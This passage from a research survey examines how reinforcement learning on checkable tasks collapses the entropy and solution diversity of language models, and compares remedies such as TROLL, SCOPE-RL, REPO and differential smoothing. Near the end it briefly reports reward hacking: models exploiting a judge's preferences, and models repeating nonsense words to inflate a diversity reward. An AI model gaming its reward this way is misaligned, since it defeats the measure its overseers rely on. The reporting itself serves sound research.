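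Otto and colleagues also added an entropy floor β. They multiply the standard deviations by exp((β − H)/d), where H is the current entropy and d is the number of action dimensions. This brings a Gaussian's entropy to exactly β. The floor starts at the policy's initial entropy and decays towards a value chosen in advance. Unlike a trust region, the floor does not depend on the latest policy, so its final value is a fixed lower bound on entropy for the whole run.

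The table gives the average reward at the end of training, over 40 runs per setting.

| Task | KL | KL with floor | Wasserstein | Wasserstein with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,583 | 3,171 | 3,390 | 3,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,255 | 4,584 | 3,692 | 4,213 |
| Ant | 3,335 | 3,437 | 3,086 | 3,361 |
| Humanoid | 5,510 | 5,430 | 5,057 | 5,844 |

The entropy floor mostly helped on the harder tasks and lowered reward on Walker2d. A Gaussian has only one peak, so the floor keeps actions spread around a single average rather than preserving several distinct behaviours. TROLL kept the KL projection but not the floor.

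### TROLL against clipping

Becker and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They compared TROLL with clipping in five algorithms, including Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++, which normalise advantages differently from GRPO. The table gives success rates on 1,024 held-out mathematics problems.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
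|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% | 38.9% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 9.3% | 39.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 32.3% | 38.0% |

TROLL did better in 28 of 30 comparisons across the training problems and other mathematics benchmarks. GSPO with clipping diverged on both models, so the large gaps between it and TROLL mainly reflect stability. The gains transferred unevenly across benchmarks. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, TROLL raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 43.9% to 54.7%, but lowered it on MATH500 from 88.9% to 81.2%. On programming problems, TROLL improved success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points.

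TROLL generally kept more token entropy than clipping while reaching higher success rates. In the programming runs with clipping, success rose as entropy fell, and the 8-billion-parameter model improved rapidly around step 40 as its entropy dropped rapidly. Both methods constrained slightly more than 0.1% of tokens for most of training, so TROLL's extra entropy did not come from constraining many more tokens.

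One likely explanation is that a KL limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further than clipping does. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, clipping at a ratio of 1.2 removes the incentive to go beyond 0.00012, while a KL limit of 0.05 nats allows an increase to about 0.013.

Becker and colleagues also varied the radius on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A radius of 0.01 slowed learning but led to similar success, and a radius of 0.25 led to lower success. As they state, TROLL does not constrain the policy to a fixed reference, so the projection does not guarantee the higher entropy observed in the experiments.

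### SCOPE-RL: steering entropy to a chosen level

*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to hold average token entropy near a target. In the paper's GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell from 0.237 to 0.040 nats. The usual remedies were hard to tune. Raising the weight of an entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered average accuracy from 51.7% to 47.2%, and upper clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.5 gave about 47% accuracy.

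SCOPE-RL adds about 64 correct answers to the 4,096 ordinary samples in each update. It samples the extra answers at a temperature of

1 + target entropy − current entropy,

restricted to between 0.8 and 1.2. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. When entropy is below the target, the extra answers contain more unlikely tokens than usual, and reinforcing them raises entropy. When entropy is above the target, the extra answers are more typical, and reinforcing them lowers it.

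The method relies on a deliberate bias, because the extra answers do not represent the current policy. When Wang and colleagues applied the standard correction for this mismatch, entropy declined again. Sampling the extra answers at the ordinary temperature also failed to preserve entropy, which fell to 0.018 nats by step 350.

Wang and colleagues then tested four targets. The average covers seven mathematics benchmarks, including two years of AIME problems.

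| Method | Target entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 51.6% | 32.1% | 11.0% |
| SCOPE-RL | 0.25 | 53.0% | 37.9% | 11.3% |
| SCOPE-RL | 0.50 | 54.8% | 36.4% | 18.9% |
| SCOPE-RL | 0.75 | 53.5% | 33.6% | 15.1% |
| SCOPE-RL | 1.00 | 53.1% | 33.2% | 15.6% |

Average accuracy was highest at an entropy target of 0.50, so more entropy was not always better. NVIDIA also found that a tighter lower clipping limit kept entropy higher but gave worse validation scores. The best entropy target is still uncertain, because the runs comparing targets used a single random seed. AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, also accounts for more than half of the gap in average accuracy between the targets of 0.25 and 0.50.

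The advantage over GRPO is better supported, since all four targets beat it. Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds and equal numbers of samples. SCOPE-RL scored 11.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.7% for GRPO. Its lead on MATH500 was smaller, at 54.3% against 52.9%, and within the variation between runs.

Even the lowest entropy target was slightly above the 0.237 nats at which the GRPO run began, so the experiment tests raising entropy more than preserving it. SCOPE-RL also did not hold entropy exactly at its target. With a target of 0.50 nats, entropy averaged 0.31 in the first pass through the data and between 0.40 and 0.43 in the next three. With two other clipping settings, it ended at 0.50 and 0.58.

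SCOPE-RL also improved coverage, the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 24, the GRPO model 22 and the SCOPE-RL model 26. On AIME 2025 the figures were 22, 19 and 23. During training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of problems on which every sampled answer was wrong fell from 42% to 32% with SCOPE-RL, but only from 41% to 40% with GRPO. The extra entropy seems to have helped the model find solutions to hard problems. But a problem counts as solved after one solution, so these figures do not measure how many methods the model kept for each problem.

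### REPO and ADAPO: returning to the starting entropy

Petrenko and colleagues set the target to the policy's entropy at the start of training. Their first method, REPO, subtracts β × L from each token's advantage, where L is the token's log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability. This lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. If β is the same for every token at a position, the method is equivalent to an entropy bonus, but it needs only the sampled token's log-probability instead of the whole vocabulary's.

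The experiments used REPO-R, a version that makes β proportional to the size of the advantage. On average, it gives more credit to rare correct tokens and penalises rare incorrect ones less. A controller doubles the coefficient when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level. The controller can also reverse the coefficient's sign to lower entropy. The second method, ADAPO, adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit between 0.20 and 0.32, by 5% at a time, and leaves the advantages unchanged.

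Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps. Training with GRPO cut entropy by nearly 90%. Training with RLOO, which used only fresh samples, cut it considerably less. REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, the methods they modify.

Test accuracy correlated more strongly with entropy over the whole run than with entropy at the end. Runs whose entropy differed only in the final steps performed about equally well. The correlation was weaker on AIME than on AppWorld. It also does not prove that entropy caused the gains, because the runs often used different algorithms.

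In a second experiment, Petrenko and colleagues tested whether a collapsed model could still learn something new. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the opposite order. In both cases, the GRPO model did significantly worse in the second stage than models that had kept more entropy. These results, averaged over three seeds, suggest that collapse makes a model worse at learning a new task, even though the first task's score does not show it.

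RLOO without an entropy controller produced the best AppWorld results. With Qwen3-32B, it completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the highest score on the benchmark when the paper was submitted. RLOO waits for new samples after each update, whereas methods that reuse samples can generate answers and train at the same time. The controllers narrowed the gap between RLOO and those methods.

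### Collapse from 16-bit rounding

The record RLOO run also used float16 instead of bfloat16, whose rounding errors contributed to the collapse in the DAPO run. A widely used training library rounds the model's outputs to bfloat16 by default, even when it has calculated the log-probabilities in 32-bit precision.

The bfloat16 format stores so few significant digits that log-probabilities between −4 and −8 are rounded to steps of 0.031. Rounding both the old and the new log-probability can therefore change the probability ratio by about 3%. These errors are symmetric in the log-ratio, but exponentiating them raises the average ratio, as Petrenko and colleagues prove. By their formula, this upward bias averages less than 0.01% for such tokens, so the much larger errors on individual tokens near a clipping limit may matter more.

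The fix is to keep the outputs in full precision and train in float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16. Training in float16 also reduces the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them.

Petrenko and colleagues conclude that rounding, rather than the algorithms themselves, may have caused some of the collapse that other researchers reported. Rounding cannot explain all of it, because RLOO also lost entropy, even though it does not clip ratios and rounding the outputs made no measurable difference to it. A comparison between a constraint and ordinary clipping is still hard to interpret unless both runs used the same numerical precision.

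### KL penalties to a reference model

NVIDIA tested three remedies for collapse on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001, DAPO's higher clipping limit, and an entropy bonus that switched on below a target all reduced the drop. NVIDIA found the entropy bonus the most flexible but sensitive to the chosen target, and used the KL penalty and higher clipping limit together in its long training run.

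That run also showed that a fixed reference can become a problem. When NVIDIA extended the first stage without resetting the reference, scores on the Codeforces programming benchmark fell sharply. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores continued to improve. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's internal state, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the reference.

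The benefit from such a small penalty is surprising, since at β = 0.0001 even small reward differences make the best policy nearly deterministic. The penalty may have helped by preserving the base model's relative odds of equally correct answers, or it may have slowed the loss of entropy without changing the final policy much. NVIDIA tracked token entropy, which cannot distinguish these explanations.

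A heavier penalty can reduce accuracy. In the theorem-proving runs by Kruszewski and colleagues, a penalty of β = 0.1 improved coverage but lowered success on the first attempt. A penalty can also fail to prevent collapse, as it did in most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs where the model chose between two numbers.

Many recent methods drop the KL penalty because it keeps the model close to its reference. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, instead vary the prompts by giving each training question one of 13 templates (35 for one model). They use some templates to ask for reasoning inside special tags and others to ask the model to check its work. The reward includes a score for following the requested format.

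With this method, collapse came substantially later than with GRPO or DAPO on three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1 to 4 percentage points higher than with DAPO. When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards, the model ignored the templates and still collapsed early. The variety comes from rewarding different formats for different prompts, and a model could produce every format while always solving a given problem by the same method.

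The usual KL measurement can also mislead about what a penalty has preserved. In the running example, the base model gives A, B and C shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we can compare two policies by their divergences from it.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL(π ‖ π₀) | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Later | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.000001 | 0.22 | 2.26 |

Moving from the first policy to the second would reduce the usual reverse KL by 40%, even though C would almost disappear, while the forward KL would more than quadruple. Training code estimates the reverse KL from the policy's own answers, so once C stops appearing in them, no sample directly reinforces it.

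### Fixing the centre of the projection

TROLL enforces a hard limit around the previous policy π_old, which changes during training, while the entropy controllers and KL penalties use a fixed target or reference without a hard limit. Putting a hard limit around a fixed reference would need only a small change to TROLL's formula, replacing π_old with the base model π₀. The network would also have to match its projection closely, and TROLL uses only a soft penalty for this.

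If a single token determined the behaviour, exact projection with a radius of 0.05 nats would keep a behaviour with a base share of 50% below 66% for the whole run, and one with a base share of 5% could not exceed about 13%.

This protection can fail when the choice of behaviour depends on many tokens, because small divergences add up. If the base model has a 95.2% chance of continuing with a method at each of 60 tokens, it completes the method about 5% of the time. Raising each chance to 100% adds a divergence of 0.049 nats per token, so the model could stay within the limit at every token while the method's share rose to 100%.

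Applying the same radius to the whole answer would cap the method at 13%, but it would equally cap improvement on a problem the base model solves 5% of the time.

None of the language-model experiments projects onto a fixed set, so they don't test this trade-off. They also cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly mathematics and code, although NVIDIA added logic puzzles, science questions and instruction following, and AppWorld requires longer interactions. The largest model has 32 billion parameters. The same limits could affect open-ended writing differently, because a prompt there has many acceptable answers and a learned model supplies the reward.

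## Measurements: diversity of tokens, meanings and behaviours

Methods such as SCOPE-RL and REPO control token entropy because training software can compute it at every step. But a model's token entropy can stay steady while the model loses most of its ways of answering. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore measured diversity at more than one level, and the results often differed between levels.

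### How output entropy divides

If every output belongs to exactly one behaviour, the chain rule for entropy gives

H(outputs) = H(behaviours) + Σ π(b) × H(wordings within behaviour b).

Suppose a model used to tell four jokes equally often, each in ten equally likely phrasings, and after training tells only one joke, in 100 equally likely phrasings. Behaviour entropy has fallen from ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats to zero, but output entropy has risen from ln 40 ≈ 3.7 nats to ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. A floor on output entropy would not have prevented the loss of the other three jokes.

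Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, apply the chain rule to RLVR. They first divide answers by whether the automatic check accepts them:

H(outputs) = H(pass or fail) + P(pass) × H(accepted answers) + P(fail) × H(rejected answers).

A large fall in entropy can be harmless. Suppose the base model solves a problem a quarter of the time, using two methods equally often, and otherwise makes one of eight equally likely mistakes. If each method and each mistake has only one wording, the model's entropy is 2.3 nats. A trained model that always succeeds and still uses both methods equally has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which is 70% lower.

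Yu and colleagues then apply the chain rule to accepted answers with valid reasoning, grouped by solution method. The exponential of the entropy over methods gives an effective number of methods. Two equally common methods count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as 1.4.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR objectives. The ranking by token entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the final models scored 61% and 71% on MATH500. In all 12 trained models, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so a controller that preserves token entropy may partly preserve uncertainty about mistakes.

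Yu and colleagues found that the effective number of methods fell after training in every model for which they could report it. They ran only one seed per setting. They also did not measure how much the wording varied within a method, so the experiment gives only one of the two terms in the chain rule.

### Token entropy and variety of meaning

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* measures strategic variety with semantic entropy, which stayed high as token entropy collapsed. To compute it, the researchers extracted phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions, which include planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". Semantic entropy is the entropy of the frequencies of these planning phrases.

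They attribute the drop in average token entropy to the model becoming certain about routine steps such as arithmetic, which account for most tokens. Fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens belonged to planning phrases.

This is good evidence that token entropy can exaggerate the loss of variety, but semantic entropy measures the variety of planning phrases within solutions rather than the variety of whole methods. One long solution can contain many planning phrases, and solutions grew longer as semantic entropy rose. A model could score highly and still solve each problem by the same method every time.

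*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic entropy" in a different sense. It groups solutions by final answer, so a model that always reaches the correct number has a semantic entropy of zero, however many methods it uses. This suits the paper's purpose of ordering training problems by difficulty, but it does not measure variety among correct solutions.

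Token entropy can also be high when variety is low. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. On science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but gained less from repeated attempts. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation had a slightly higher pass@1 (72.7% against 71.9%) but a lower pass@16 (78.7% against 83.6%). In a path-finding task, adding a diversity reward to GRPO made the model's routes more varied, but token entropy did not reflect the difference.

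One reason for such mismatches is that a few tokens can determine which method a solution uses but have little effect on the average. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measures where alternative solutions to arithmetic problems lose probability. After 25 steps of PPO, their log-probability had fallen by 4.50 nats per token in the opening segment, but by only 0.28 in the rest. A fall of 4.50 nats divides a token's probability by about 90.

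The model had largely stopped starting alternative solutions on its own, but it could often still complete one when the researchers supplied the opening. Between steps 50 and 275, its success at completing them rose while the entropy of its own openings fell.

Diversity at the different levels can also move together. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives extra reward to uncommon solution ideas, and token entropy stayed higher than with GRPO on all three model families tested. Rewarding token entropy directly has worked less well. *DyJR* (2026) reports average accuracy of 29.7% for GRPO with a standard token-entropy bonus and 29.8% without it.

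Jin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between token entropy and the variety of phrases in a model's answers. They varied the weight of an entropy bonus and measured variety as the proportion of distinct sequences of one to five words or word pieces. This measure also rises when answers describe the same method in different words, so the correlation doesn't show that higher token entropy goes with more varied methods.

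### BODHI: different ways to continue a solution

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, measured variety at individual steps of a solution. They collected about 20,000 solutions that a range of leading models wrote for 235 AIME problems, all with correct answers, and split them into steps. A language model judge then merged steps with the same meaning, turning the solutions to each problem into a tree whose branches are different ways to continue. Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found five errors.

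For the main comparison, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on another model's solutions (distillation), then trained them further with RLVR. They chose 200 points in the trees and sampled 128 continuations at each, from the models before and after RLVR. The judge grouped the continuations by meaning.

| Change after RLVR | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
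| Entropy over groups | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups observed | −2.25 | −7.97 |

All the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The first row gives the top share, which is the share of the most common choice, at a single step. The increases are modest but could compound over a solution. If the most common choice rose from 50% to 57% at each of ten successive branches, the path that always takes it would become about 3.7 times as likely.

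A second test kept the continuations fixed and compared how strongly each model preferred one over another. In all four model families, the RLVR model had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings than the distilled model. In three families, this difference was larger than the corresponding difference for two wordings of the same step, although for Qwen3-8B the gap could be due to chance. Greater certainty about wording therefore does not explain the whole loss of diversity. For two of the families, however, the RLVR and distilled models were trained separately from the same pretrained model, so comparing them does not show a change during RL.

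Some of the lost continuations may have been mistakes. Saha and colleagues checked this with mazes, where a program can identify every illegal move. They trained Qwen3-8B on example solutions and then with RLVR, and tested it on 500 mazes after each stage.

| Test condition | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 7.6% solved | 13.0% solved |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% solved | 39.2% solved |

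RLVR improved normal performance, but the earlier model did much better once the program blocked illegal moves. This suggests that RLVR taught the model to avoid walls but also narrowed its choice among legal moves. The model's average probability of turning back from a dead end rose from 0.7% to 15.4%, so the narrowing did not make it worse at escaping dead ends.

### What pass@k leaves out

Many studies use pass@k as a stand-in for diversity. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

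pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Average pass@k over a benchmark depends on how success is distributed across problems. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 above 99.99%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures. Either model could use one method per problem or several with the same scores, because the number of methods does not appear in the pass@k formula.

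If training lowers pass@k at large k, the model has lost most of its chance of solving some problems.

The relationship between pass@k and token entropy also varies by task. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and correlated its entropy with pass@64 on several benchmarks. The correlation was 0.59 on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, 0.46 on MATH500 and 0.13 on AIME 2024, but −0.19 on a programming benchmark and −0.32 on a test of instruction following.

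In a related experiment, the model was trained on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 varied ones. Final token entropy was 0.024 instead of 0.118 nats. Average pass@64 on mathematics was also lower, at 69.6% instead of 74.4%, but average accuracy on a single attempt was slightly higher, at 45.1% instead of 44.1%.

### Differential smoothing

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, try to preserve variety among correct answers but not among incorrect ones. They attribute collapse to two biases. *Selection bias* arises because common correct answers are more likely to appear in a finite sample and earn a reward. *Reinforcement bias* arises because the best policy under a KL penalty adds more probability to common correct answers, even when every correct answer is rewarded. This second bias does not reduce variety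 among correct answers, because equally rewarded answers keep the probability ratios they had in the base model.

Differential smoothing changes the reward for a correct answer y to

1 − γ ln π₀(y),

which gives a larger bonus to answers that are less likely under the base model. The full method also penalises incorrect answers, with larger penalties for less likely ones. With a KL penalty of weight β, the probabilities of correct answers under the best policy become proportional to

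π₀(y)^(1 − γ/β).

Suppose A and B are both correct, with base shares of 0.5 and 0.3. Without the bonus, A makes up 62.5% of correct answers. Setting γ to half of β lowers this to 56%, and setting γ equal to β makes A and B equally common, as MARA does. Giving wrong answers the bonus too would not change the ratio of A to B, but it would make unlikely mistakes more common.

Gai and colleagues state a theorem that, within the same limit on distance from the base model, differential smoothing can match or improve on this general bonus in both accuracy and diversity. The diversity inequality as printed contradicts their definition, under which a lower value means more diversity. The formula for the best policy suggests the inequality is misprinted.

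In practice, the method adds the bonus to the advantage and uses the probabilities from the previous update instead of the base model's. Gai and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle of combining three or four numbers to reach a target, and on mathematics benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 was 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and pass@64 was 0.5 to 6.7 points higher.

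They also compared both methods with the model before RL. The table gives the change in pass@k, in percentage points.

| Number of attempts | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

At 8,192 attempts, GRPO's pass@k ended below the original model's, while differential smoothing's stayed above it. This is evidence of better coverage, but it doesn't establish that the model kept more methods, because Gai and colleagues measure diversity by pass@k. The differential smoothing bonus, like MARA's, also favours unlikely texts rather than unlikely methods.

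Their results suggest that the value of extra entropy depends on the task. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 valid solutions, but raised it by 3.4% on Countdown problems with an average of 15.7. Two tasks with averages in between followed the same pattern, but four tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

### Similar answers from released models

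Public models often give similar answers to open-ended prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that outputs were highly similar across many model families and sizes. Such observations cannot isolate the effect of RL, because developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often on preference pairs with DPO before RL, using different data at each stage. Comparing the released model with its pretrained version shows only the combined effect of all these stages.

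Olmo 3, an open model family, allows a closer comparison because its developers released checkpoints from each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers per prompt from these checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the changes as percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
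|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the first two versions, most of the loss came before RL. RL had a small effect on average but a large one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's. RL-Zero kept much more diversity overall, but it was much less accurate on GSM8K (50% to 61%, against 93% for Think), so it does not show what RL would do to a model as capable as Think.

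In creative writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the loss of semantic diversity came from removing mistakes. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers was 83% on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one programming benchmark.

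The effect of the RL stage also differs between model families. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares four stages of OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, using ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Diversity fell at every stage, including RLVR. But in the Olmo 3 Think model, diversity rose slightly during RL, perhaps because supervised fine-tuning had already removed so much of it.

### When one kind of variety replaces another

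If a constraint only moves concentration to another level, diversity should hold steady at the constrained level and fall elsewhere. Lee and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with three methods that reward diversity. DQO rewards distance between embeddings, DIVER-TD rewards different wording, and DIVER-ED rewards different equations.

Approaches were counted on 469 mathematics problems, each with at least three known approaches. GPT-5.2 grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach. Its judgements agreed with human labels 85% of the time, and using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, led to the same conclusions. The table gives pass@32 and the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions.

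| Method | pass@32, 3B | Approaches, 3B | pass@32, 7B | Approaches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 60.3% | 2.30 | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4% | 1.79 | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 63.9% | 1.85 | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| DIVER-TD | 65.9% | 1.52 | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| DIVER-ED | 66.7% | 1.88 | 71.1% | 1.57 |

The diversity methods preserved the kind of variety they rewarded, but the number of approaches fell in every run. Pass@32 rose in all but one run, so using it to measure variety would have suggested an increase. All three diversity methods left fewer approaches than plain GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, but two of them left slightly more with the smaller model, so the evidence that these rewards made the loss worse is mixed.

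A separate test by Lee and colleagues suggests why the rewards failed to preserve different approaches. They reworded solutions without changing the approach. By common measures of text and embedding distance, solutions with the same approach were then further apart than the original solutions with different approaches. A model can therefore earn a reward for diversity by rewording, without learning or keeping another approach.

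When rewarded according to the judge's assessment of approaches, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a cruder version of this failure. RL that targeted diversity increased the semantic distance between conversations only because the models repeated different nonsense words in each one.

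There is little direct evidence for displacement. Lee and colleagues tested only mathematics, on two sizes of one model family, and they rewarded diversity rather than imposing hard limits. None of their runs capped the share of one behaviour and tracked which others gained. The results therefore do not show whether a cost limit would make a language model collapse onto B instead of A, as a budget of 0.2 does in the three-behaviour example.
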